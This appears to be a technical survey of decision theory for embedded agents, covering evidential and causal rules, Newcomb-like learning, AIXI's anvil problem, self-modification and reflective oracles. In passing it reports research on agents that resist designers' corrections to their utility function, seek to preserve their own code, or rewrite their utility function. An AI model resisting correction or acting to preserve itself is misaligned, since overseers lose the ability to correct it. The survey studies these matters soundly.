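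The causal rule has a difficulty that these examples don't show. When the agent evaluates an action in advance, it values later steps using the beliefs it will have then, and those beliefs will treat the action as evidence. Suppose that in the original kitten problem the illness appears one step after the choice. The causal rule now values petting at −3.3 and refraining at −0.3, as the evidential rule does, so the agent refrains. A planner could avoid this by keeping the chance of infection at 20% throughout. But an agent that plans this way will decide to pet the kitten and skip the treatment that costs 3, then change its mind about the treatment once it has petted the kitten.

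A modeller can also reverse which action the causal values favour without changing any probability that the agent could observe. The modeller could replace the hidden infection with illness that occurs at random, with probability 0.43 after petting and 0.03 after refraining. The evidential values stay the same, and the causal values become equal to them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state and what counts as chance.

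### Why every action needs some probability

An evidential agent can't evaluate an action that its model assigns zero probability, because the calculation divides zero by zero, as it did for Emmy. Everitt and colleagues therefore require μ(a | s, h) to be positive for every action, in every hidden state and after every history possible in that state. For the same reason, the predictor in their version of Newcomb's problem must have some chance of error.

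This makes the model wrong about the agent by design. Given the numbers above, an evidential agent that never pets kittens still believes it has a 42% chance of petting this one. Everitt and colleagues accept the mismatch and assume the model is accurate in the ways that matter to the agent.

Making the probabilities more realistic causes a different problem. Suppose the agent knows that it would pet a kitten only by a slip, which happens once in a thousand times if it is infected and once in a million if it is healthy. Petting would then be almost certain proof of infection, and its evidential value would be about −9. If slips were equally common in both conditions, petting would be no evidence of infection, and its value would be −1. The value of petting therefore depends on how the agent malfunctions, which seems irrelevant to whether it should pet the kitten.

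Another worry about the policy-evidential rule is that an agent might try to make rain unlikely by planning to do something very improbable whenever it rains. Everitt and colleagues reply that this plan is not time consistent, because when it did rain, the agent would usually prefer to do something else.

### An agent that knows its own urges

The evidential argument against petting depends on the agent learning about its infection by acting. But an agent whose parasite attracts it to cats might notice the attraction first. If the agent already knows about the attraction through which the parasite works, petting the cat adds no further evidence of infection. This is the "tickle defence" of evidential decision theory, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed.

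Suppose that 90% of infected people and 15% of others feel a strong urge to pet the kitten, and that people pet it with probability 0.98 if they feel the urge and 0.18 if they don't. The overall probability of petting is still 0.9 for infected people and 0.3 for others. An agent that feels the urge has a 60% chance of infection whether or not it pets the kitten, so petting is worth −5 and refraining −6. Without the urge, the chance is about 3%, so petting is worth 0.7 and refraining −0.3. The evidential agent now pets the kitten in either case.

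The action depends on the hidden state only through the agent's own state z, which the agent can observe. This restores the POMDP's condition that the action is independent of the world state given what the agent knows. A modeller can then put the parasite in S, count the urge as an observation and use an ordinary POMDP. The defence fails if the agent can't observe the part of its own state through which the hidden cause affects the action.

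Eells argued that a common cause can influence a rational choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and that a sophisticated agent knows what these are. If so, an evidential agent also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes David Lewis's reply that decision theory should also advise agents that are only partly rational, including those that can't tell how strong their desires are before they act. Huttegger answers that no normative theory works for agents unable to apply it, and that causal decision theory also makes heavy demands, such as weighing all the relevant causal relationships. His answer is reasonable when comparing ideal versions of the two theories. For a planning model, Lewis's reply is stronger, because the modeller has to specify how much of its own state the agent can actually observe.

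Brian Skyrms raised a different objection. He assumed that the correlation between the choice and the box's contents fades as the agent becomes certain what it will do. An undecided evidential agent first leans toward taking one box, but as it grows more certain, the correlation weakens until both options have the same value. If it leaned any further, taking both boxes would look better, so it remains undecided. Huttegger solves this by letting the agent keep examining its attitudes even when the options are tied. The correlation then continues to fade, and the agent ends up taking both boxes. This solution doesn't work if the predictor knows something about the agent that the agent can't learn by introspection. Huttegger says that such an agent does not act with "integrity", because something other than its beliefs, desires and decision rule influences its choice.

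Neal defines Newcomb's problem so that the tickle defence cannot apply. In his version, nothing that people know about themselves, including an initial leaning toward one box, may change the probability that the predictor is right given what they choose. Evidential decision theory then recommends one box, and Neal counts this against it. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* argues that the defence is not enough even where the correlation disappears. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains, but in other problems the best action depends on the state of the world, and deliberation can settle on the wrong action.

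### Learning when the world responds to the policy

A program that learns by trial and error doesn't start with a decision theory, but its method of learning can lead it to act as if it had one. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies Q-learning and similar methods, in which the program increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimated value. In the paper's "Newcomblike decision processes", rewards and transitions depend on the policy as well as the state and the action.

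The paper's practical example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers don't know which it has picked. Careful days have fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so the experiment favors careful driving. But if the company makes every car careful and other drivers find out, they may cut in front of the cars more often. Journeys would then become much longer, and some of the safety gain would disappear. The experiment measured the effect of careful actions, but the company needed to know the effect of a careful policy.

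Their version of Newcomb's problem shows how learning goes wrong. The agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. A full box pays 10, and taking both boxes adds 5. On average, one box pays 10p and both boxes pay 10p + 5. The agent as a whole earns

p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

so it does best by always taking one box, which earns 10. At any fixed p, though, taking both boxes pays 5 more. The learner's estimates reflect this, and it shifts toward taking both until it earns only 5.

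Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call a policy "ratifiable" if every action it uses is the best one given that the agent has that policy. If the learner settles on a policy and its value estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring can avoid this policy by luck, because if it always takes one box, it never finds out that taking both would pay more.

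A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but the learner may never settle on it. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo and dies if Death has predicted its choice. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional random exploration, can't settle on even odds, but a "softmax" learner, whose choice probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates, can. In simulations of an unequal version, where the best policy is to choose Aleppo with probability 2/3, softmax learners reliably found that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which softmax learners almost surely never settle on any policy.

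The outcome depends on what the predictor predicts. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process describes the problem if the predictor predicts the actual choice with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the learner would average about $990,000 by taking one box and $11,000 by taking both, so it would learn to take one.

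Enlarging the world state is enough in some of these problems. If other drivers judge the car by how it has driven in the past, its reputation is part of the world, and careful driving today affects how they behave tomorrow. A planner that looks far enough ahead can account for this. But if the predictor reads the agent's program, there may be no past behavior to put in the state. The prediction depends on the policy itself. A solver that treats the policy as a fixed part of S will still recommend the best action given that policy, which in Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes.

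Bell and colleagues suggest that a program could instead learn the value of whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds on their result with an agent for small, single-state Newcomb-like problems. The agent plans with a "lower expectation", the lowest expected reward across a set of possible environments. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues study environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent usually has to reflect on itself to do well in these environments.

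Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent whose reward is an overseer's estimate of how good its action was. The overseer also needs a decision theory to calculate that estimate, and the agent's behavior can follow either its own theory or the overseer's, depending on the situation. An agent built to follow the causal rule may therefore take one box if its overseer scores actions by the evidential rule.

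## An agent that the world can damage or rewrite

Fires, falling objects and software updates can destroy or change an agent's decision rule, whereas a predictor that reads the rule leaves it unchanged. The tiger problem does not model this possibility, although a real tiger could leave a robot unable to make any more choices.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step of ordinary work. With a discount factor of 0.9, working forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. At one step, the agent can instead take a shortcut that gives a reward of 3 but has a 50% chance of disabling it permanently. A planner that assumes the agent's policy will always run calculates the shortcut's value as 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, so it takes the shortcut. If the model includes a "disabled" agent state, in which the agent receives no reward, the shortcut's value is 3 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 7.5, so the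 agent should keep working.

The error grows if the same shortcut is available at every step. The first planner then calculates the plan's value as 30, which is the value of earning 3 at every step forever. The agent actually takes two shortcuts on average before it stops working, and the plan is worth 3/(1 − 0.45), or about 5.5.

### AIXI and the anvil

The best-known agent with this blind spot is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world. A POMDP planner has one model of the world, whereas AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the definition. Each hypothesis ν is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns probabilities for its percepts. After history h and action a, AIXI predicts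 the next percept e with a weighted average:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν, h) · ν(e | h, a), with the sum over all hypotheses ν.

Each hypothesis ν starts with weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write down therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Bayes' rule then shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the percepts best. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so researchers use it as a theoretical standard and build approximations.

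AIXI's hypotheses all take the agent's actions as input, and none describes the process that chooses them. A robot running an approximation of AIXI could learn that anvils flatten computers, including computers just like its own, but it couldn't form the hypothesis that an anvil would change how it chooses its next action. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have concluded that such a robot might drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, a failure known as the anvil problem.

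In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) presents Yudkowsky's argument that the fault lies in Solomonoff induction, the method AIXI uses to make predictions. Solomonoff induction looks for short programs that output the observer's experiences. Bensinger explains that this puts a barrier between the observer's thinking and the programs that might be causing its experiences. A closer approximation of AIXI would have the same barrier.

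The post is the last of five in which Bensinger sets out the problem of "naturalized induction", or how to find a method of prediction whose hypotheses describe a physical world that includes the agent's own hardware. Each hypothesis would also need a "bridge" that links states of the hardware to what the agent perceives and thinks. With a bridge, a robot could reason from "the anvil will crush this chip" to "I will have no more thoughts". Nate Soares's follow-up report, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), divides the task in two. The agent must infer from its sensory data a universe that contains and computes it, and learn to achieve goals in that universe.

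A technical obstacle makes this harder. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and AIXI itself is uncomputable, so no hypothesis can contain an exact copy of AIXI. (Reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about such agents, are one attempt to get around this.)

### Death as missing probability

The anvil argument is too strong if it means that AIXI cannot anticipate its own end. Some of the programs it considers run forever but at some point stop producing percepts. The probabilities that such a program gives to the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall,

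L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a), with the sum over percepts e,

as the probability that the agent dies after taking action a. A policy turns a history that ends in a percept into an action, so an agent that receives no percept can't act.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximizes expected reward behaves exactly as if the missing probability were the probability of entering a permanent "death state" where its reward is always 0. Both versions give 7.5 for the shortcut.

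Because death is always worth 0, whether the agent avoids it depends on how high or low the other rewards are. In an ordinary problem that never ends, subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If we subtract 4 from every reward in the shortcut example, work gives −3 a step and is worth −30. The shortcut is now worth −1 + 0.45 × (−30) = −14.5, so the agent takes it. A shortcut that always killed the agent would be better still, at −1. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. When the risk of death is 50%, subtracting only 0.6 is enough to make the agent take the shortcut, even though work still gives 0.4 a step.

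They suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an AI system would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They acknowledge that a suicidal system would itself be dangerous. A modeller who doesn't want this effect can include the death state in the model and subtract 4 from its reward too. The shortcut is then worth −32.5, against −30 for work, so work again ranks higher.

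AIXI also becomes more confident that it is safe the longer it survives. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between two hypotheses: that the shortcut is harmless, and that it kills half the time. Each time the agent survives the shortcut, the odds in favor of "harmless" double, so after five trips it is 97% confident in that hypothesis. Only the agent's death could count against "harmless", and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, tends to zero whatever the true risk.

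This is a correct use of Bayes' rule. If the shortcut really is deadly, only one agent in 32 survives taking it five times and is misled. But it means that an agent can't learn from its own close calls to fear sudden death unless they also hurt. An agent that has never taken the shortcut keeps its original odds that the shortcut is deadly, so AIXI can become sure that it will live forever on its present course and still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it.

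### Could AIXI learn to be careful?

AIXI can therefore represent death as an end to its percepts, but it still has to connect that end with anvils before it drops one. Bensinger's post *The Problem with AIXI* includes a dialogue with Xia, a defender of AIXI who thinks the right rewards would be enough. Xia proposes that designers lower the robot's reward a little as it lifts the anvil above its head, and reward it for moving away from the rim of a volcano. The robot would learn to avoid such situations without understanding what damage is.

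Bensinger replies that some dangers give no warning until it is too late. That is true for any learner, but a learner could still generalize from a few painful experiences to many dangers. A rule that all bodily damage gives low reward is shorter than a rule that fire, lava and acid give low reward but anvils may give high reward, so AIXI would give the first rule more weight. Humans also avoid deadly accidents that they have only seen happen to others. But when they think "that could happen to me", they are thinking about their own bodies and minds, which AIXI's hypotheses leave out.

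Cole Wyeth defends AIXI in *Responses to All Criticisms of AIXI* but grants that it is a dualist. Wyeth points out that humans were dualists too for thousands of years and survived, presumably because evolution protected them with things such as pain. This supports Xia's proposal more than it supports AIXI's method of reasoning, because people who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly even though they know they have bodies.

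Wyeth also proposes a small extension that lets AIXI learn from harmless tampering. The modified agent uses its percepts to work out what it would have chosen at each past step, and disregards the record of what it did. Suppose engineers interfere with the robot's processor so that its arm moves left when its rule selects right, and the robot sees the arm move. The simplest explanation is that events in the processor can override its choices. If the robot has learned some physics, it can predict that an anvil falling on its head would override them permanently. It then has a reason to avoid falling anvils, even though it never considers that its choices might come from the processor.

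Let f be any computable process that alters the actions of a modified version of AIXI. The modified agent provably earns as much reward as ordinary AIXI would in a world whose rules included f. In effect, it treats damage to its decision rule as damage to its actuators.

The proof assumes that the agent still computes the right choice despite the interference. This reasonably describes a robot with a cut wire, but a crushed or reprogrammed processor doesn't compute the right choice at all. The difference hardly matters when an anvil falls on the robot, because its choices stop having any effect either way. It matters more for upgrades. An approximation of AIXI that received more computing power might interpret its earlier, poorer choices as interference and seek still more power to prevent it, but nobody has proved that it would.

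The defence also works only if engineers tamper with the robot before it can seriously harm itself, and if the robot draws the right lesson. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives a reason to doubt that it would. The weights in AIXI depend on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. For pure prediction, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. AIXI has no such guarantee because it has to act to get its evidence, and with an unlucky choice of language it may never try the actions that would correct its first beliefs.

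In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), who are defenders of AIXI, formalize the common complaints about it as an embedded agent and try to prove that the failures occur. They focus on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

### Damage to actuators and to memory

A modeller can add "disabled" to the world state S as a state with a reward of 0 and no exit, and an ordinary solver will then compute a value of 7.5 for the shortcut. The "disabled" state therefore does not by itself justify a separate agent variable. Whether enlarging S works in general depends on which part of the agent the world damages.

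Damage to the agent's actuators is easy to model. Suppose the shortcut has a 50% chance of injuring the agent's arm, which reduces the reward for work from 1 to 0.5 a step. The shortcut is then worth 3 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5) = 9.75, slightly less than the 10 from steady work. A standard solver gives the right answer if S includes the arm's condition with the rest of the world, because the injury affects what the agent's actions achieve but not how the agent chooses them.

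Damage to memory breaks the assumption that the policy works from the true history. In the tiger problem, suppose something swaps left and right in the agent's record one time in ten, just before the agent consults it. A recorded lead of two growls on the left then gives a probability of only 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 0.88, that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of about −3.7, so the agent shouldn't do it. As with a forgetful agent, adding the record to S doesn't help, because a standard solver still works from what the agent actually heard.

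An agent can detect some tampering with its memory, but not all. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, describe a check for deterministic agents. The agent works out what it would have done at each step of the recorded history, and if any recorded action differs, the record is false. But an environment can alter the record in ways the check misses. For example, it could interact with the agent for ten steps, delete the last five from the record, change the final remaining observation and start again. The agent would still have taken every action left in the record, so it can't detect the change, however many times this happens.

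A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can still deceive a reward-seeking agent without limit. In some environments, such an agent eventually stops exploring and becomes predictable, so the environment can forge a record of exactly the actions the agent would have taken. They argue that an agent that seeks only knowledge is harder to fool because nobody can consistently predict its actions.

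They also construct an environment in which every deterministic agent fails. The environment sets the agent's memory to the same state at each step and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent's action differs from its second action. A deterministic agent therefore keeps repeating its second action and receives no reward from then on. If there are two actions, an agent that chooses by coin toss receives an average reward of one half.

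An agent that knows its memory may be false has to ask which worlds would have produced it. It doesn't even know how many steps have passed, so it is in much the same position as the absent-minded driver. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring propose to score each possible world by how often the present memory m occurs in it:

P(m) = Σ w(q) · (1/Γ) · Σ γₜ,

where the first sum is over worlds q, the second is over the steps t at which q produces m, and γₜ is a weight that favors early steps and adds up to Γ. Apart from the weights on steps, this is how a thirder counts exits.

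Once the agent also acts, the calculation leads to a regress. To predict its next choice, the agent has to simulate itself at the next step, where it again won't know its past and will have to simulate every history that could have led there. Orseau and Ring stop the regress by averaging over all action sequences, as if the agent had acted at random. They think there may be no canonical way to assign these probabilities.

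### Damage to the decision rule

Suppose the shortcut does not injure the arm but has a 50% chance of rewriting the agent so that it works on half of all steps, at random, and idles on the rest. The rewritten agent earns an average of 0.5 a step, the same as the agent with the injured arm, so the shortcut is again worth 9.75. But if the modeller simply adds "rewritten" to S, a standard solver wrongly values the shortcut at 12, because it assumes the agent can choose the best action in that state and so work at every step.

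The modeller can repair this by setting the reward in the "rewritten" state to 0.5 for every action. The solver then returns 9.75. But the "action" in that state no longer stands for anything the agent does, because the agent's new rule has become part of the environment's response. The modeller also has to know the new rule in advance, and know that the agent will follow it instead of the planner. The "rewritten" entry in S records which rule the agent is running, so it is an agent state, though it isn't labelled as one.

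*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) represents the agent's current policy separately. Each action in the paper's model has two parts, an ordinary action and the policy that the agent will use at the next step. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has in effect chosen a new policy, and so has a program that edits its own source code.

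Let u be the agent's current utility function, which scores histories as a reward function would. Two ways of valuing an action a after history h are

- ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ u + γ · V(π, h′) ]
- realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u + γ · V(πₜ₊₁, h′) ],

where h′ is the longer history, π is the agent's current policy and πₜ₊₁ is the policy that the action installs. In the shortcut example, where chance decides whether the agent's policy survives, the ignorant formula gives 12 and the realistic one gives 7.5. A third kind of agent, which Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic, judges future events by whatever utility function it will have by then.

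| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later actions to come from | Self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Its present or its future policy | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Is indifferent to it |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future policy | Avoids harmful changes |

The ignorant agent has no reason to seek or avoid damage to itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that it gives the same value to plans that differ only in the policy they install. It could wreck its circuits by accident even if its model predicted the damage, because its formula for valuing plans doesn't use that prediction.

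One example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. A hedonistic agent makes the change and stops caring about chess. A realistic agent declines because it currently cares about winning, and a future self that is content with any move would win fewer games.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, showed that an agent of this type won't modify itself, assuming it changes only when it expects a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues remove that assumption and prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses optimally by its original utility function, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. The guarantee covers only situations that actually arise.

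These results assume that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that no one else can modify it. A realistic agent also resists designers who want to correct a mistake in its utility function, and it may switch off its own exploration if exploring lowers its expected utility.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, let the environment read and write the agent's code. At each step the agent proposes its next code, and the environment returns the code that will actually run. They define a "survival agent", which gets utility only while its original code is intact, and argue that it can become too timid to learn. If it comes to suspect that an action would delete its code for one step, it may never try that action again, even if the danger has passed or never existed. They also argue that, in a simple case, a reward-seeking agent that can set its own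 reward signal behaves exactly like the survival agent, because its only remaining goal is to keep its code intact.

### When the environment runs the agent

In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent's code is in the environment, but an infinitely fast outside machine executes it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove that machine, so that the environment itself computes each successive agent. The value of a sequence of agents is

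V(π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ · u(π₁, …, πₜ) + V(π₁, …, πₜ) ], with the sum over πₜ.

Here πₜ is the whole agent at step t, including its code and memory. The environment ρ gives the probability of each possible next agent, u is the utility of the sequence so far, and γₜ is the discount weight for step t. The best agent is the initial program π₁ that leads to the highest value among all programs up to a chosen maximum length.

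This equation needs no special treatment for damage. If π₁ is a program that takes the shortcut, ρ gives a probability of one half that the next agent is disabled, and the program is worth 7.5. A program that doesn't take the shortcut is worth 10. The equation also covers rewritten rules, false memories and hardware upgrades. It accounts for the disadvantage of slow thinking too, because the world keeps changing while the environment runs the program.

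However, the equation contains no actions, such as accepting or refusing the shortcut, so an agent that is already running can't use it to choose between them. Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that produce the first program, such as its programmers, exercise "genuine choice". A designer can therefore use the equation to rank programs, much as the designer of a forgetful agent ranks rules in advance. Orseau and Ring concede that their framework makes reasoning about an agent's actions "less explicit" and could be a step backward for AI systems with narrow tasks.

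The equation is also of little use to a designer who doesn't know ρ, which stands for the laws and present state of the whole universe. Orseau and Ring say that we greatly lack insight into it. AIXI deals with an unknown environment by averaging over all computable ones, but no agent can do well in all of them once the environment has access to its code. For any agent, there is an environment that gives that agent no reward and gives every other agent a reward of 1 at every step. Because the equation assumes so little about the world and the agent, the designer has to add almost all the guidance.

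Orseau and Ring also avoid the question of how an agent should reason about itself. They calculate each program's value from outside and pick the best one, whether or not it contains a model of itself. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) use a similar model to study the question from the agent's side. Their agents approve a change to their own code only after finding a suitable proof about it. An agent can approve obviously bad changes if its proof system is so powerful that it becomes inconsistent, but can't approve even obviously good ones if the system is too weak.

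## Agents that predict their own actions

Orseau and Ring's equation covers everything the world can do to an agent, but it contains no actions for a running agent to choose between. AIXI has actions, but none of its hypotheses describes what produces them. Other researchers keep the actions and have the agent predict them, so each hypothesis describes a whole universe that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts.

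An environment gives only the probability of each percept once the agent has acted. A universe λ gives two kinds of probability:

- λ(a | h), the chance that the agent takes action a after history h
- λ(e | h, a), the chance that percept e follows.

An outside observer fitted the joint model of the reset-and-hold controller, and the controller never used that model. Here the agent uses a model of the same form to decide what to do, so its choice depends on predictions that include the choice itself.

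### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff induction to the complete record of actions and percepts and treats both alike. After history h, it predicts what would follow a possible action a by

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a), with the sum over all universes λ,

where the weights are

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ) · λ(h, a) ÷ ρ(h, a).

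Here w(λ) is the initial weight of universe λ, and λ(h, a) is the probability that λ assigns to the whole record up to and including a. Joint AIXI then uses these predictions to plan ahead as AIXI does.

In AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts well. In joint AIXI, a universe also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions, including one it is only considering. Suppose two universes have equal weight. In one, the agent goes left 90% of the time and receives a reward of 1 whichever way it goes. In the other, it goes left 10% of the time and never receives a reward. AIXI values both directions at 0.5, but joint AIXI values left at 0.9 and right at 0.1, because going left is evidence that the agent is in the rewarding universe. This is the action-evidential rule from the kitten problem, applied to every universe that a program can generate.

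The effect depends on the starting weights. If each universe's weight is the product of a policy weight and an environment weight, an action carries no information about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter show that the agent then predicts with essentially the same mixture as AIXI.

Predicting actions makes some easy environments harder to learn. One such environment returns the agent's action as its percept, 0 for 0 and 1 for 1. AIXI learns this whatever it does, because "copy the action" is one of its hypotheses and every percept confirms it. Joint AIXI has no such hypothesis on its own, since each of its universes must also assign probabilities to the actions. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem about predicting selected bits of a sequence to prove that joint AIXI can fail here. For some infinite sequence of actions, the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct percepts falls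 to zero as the steps accumulate.

As with AIXI, some programs stop producing output and leave probability missing. The repair, called normalisation, is to divide each of the remaining probabilities by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the agent then learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. The misplaced probability in the copying environment therefore belongs to programs that stop. If missing probability is interpreted as death, as Martin and colleagues suggest, joint AIXI keeps expecting that it may die, rather than coming to expect the wrong percept. Wyeth and Hutter think normalisation is unlikely to work for environments that involve chance, but this is still an open problem.

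The failure also assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, in a sequence that no program could generate. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, but nobody knows whether it learns to behave well in ordinary environments. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning don't apply. Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them matches its actual behaviour.

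### A grain of truth

Game theorists had already met this difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, each doing what is best given its beliefs about the others. They proved that the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others, as long as every player gives positive probability to the strategies that the others actually follow. That probability is the "grain of truth", and it can be tiny. If the true hypothesis starts with probability w, a Bayesian's expected prediction errors add up to at most log₂(1/w) bits over all time, or about 10 bits when w is one in a thousand.

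It is hard to find a set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The best reply to any belief about these strategies is also in the set. But if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, some best replies fall outside the set. Adding the missing replies changes what the players believe, which changes their best replies again.

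AIXI faces the same problem on a larger scale. It is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so a world that contains a second AIXI matches none of them. Adding more powerful hypotheses doesn't help by itself, because the best policy for the larger set is usually harder to compute than any hypothesis in it.

### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Programs that consult an oracle are ordinarily too powerful for it to answer questions about them, so those questions require a stronger oracle, and so on without end. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this regress in 2015 with the "reflective oracle", which answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

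Each question concerns a program T, an input x and a number p: does T output 1 on input x with probability greater than p? The oracle follows three rules:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, it answers yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, it answers no.
- In all other cases it may give either answer, or choose at random.

The freedom in the last rule prevents a paradox. Leike and colleagues describe a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would therefore be false. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The probability then equals the threshold p = 1/2, so the rules allow the coin toss.

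A program can use these yes-or-no answers to estimate a probability by halving the possible range with each question. If the true value is 0.7, the first three answers place it above 0.5, below 0.75 and above 0.625. Ten questions narrow the range to a width of less than 0.001. If T sometimes runs forever without output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the outputs 0 or 1 arbitrarily but consistently.

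With access to the oracle, an agent can therefore average the predictions of all programs that have the same access. It can also use the oracle to choose between two actions whose values, V₁ and V₂, lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + V₁ − V₂)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2. The answer is yes if the first action is better and no if the second is. The agent is itself a program that consults the oracle, so it is one of the programs it has beliefs about. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random. This is how agents come to randomize in games such as matching pennies, where a predictable player loses.

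Leike and colleagues show that the resulting set contains every computable policy and the best policies for a wide range of starting beliefs about the set. They also show that some reflective oracle is "limit computable", meaning that for each answer, a program can print a series of guesses that approach the right one, although it can't determine when its guesses are close enough.

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good behaviour when agents must also learn the rules of the game. An agent may wrongly believe that an action is disastrous, avoid it, and never discover its mistake. Leike and colleagues prove that agents still approach a Nash equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts for a while as if it were true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*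 (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the full proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, where the players know the game.

### Self-AIXI

An agent with a reflective oracle can describe itself and still plan as AIXI does, by searching for the best action at every future step. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its later actions instead. It keeps one set of beliefs about its environment and another about which policy it is running. For each action available now, it estimates the reward that would follow if it took that action and then behaved as it predicts it will.

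An agent that looks only one step ahead can, in effect, plan much further. At first, it makes a single improvement on its predicted habits. As it observes its own choices, it learns to predict that it will make such an improvement at every step. Its estimate of the future then includes one step of planning, and its current choice adds another. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI.

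One assumption is that the policy Self-AIXI follows is among those it considers, which is the grain of truth again. Catt and colleagues did not establish this, but Wyeth and colleagues construct a suitable set of policies with reflective oracles. The other assumption limits how much worse the agent's self-predicted future may become after an unusual action. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) prove in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this second assumption can fail. For some choices of the programming language that sets the starting weights, there is a computable environment where Self-AIXI never reaches the best policy. Looking a fixed number of steps further ahead doesn't help, but steadily lengthening the look-ahead does.

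Self-AIXI also keeps what it learns about itself separate from what it learns about the world. Its actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and its percepts change only its beliefs about the environment. So if it plays against an exact copy of itself, it may be almost certain that it will cooperate and still have learned nothing about what the copy will do.

### Universes that contain similar agents

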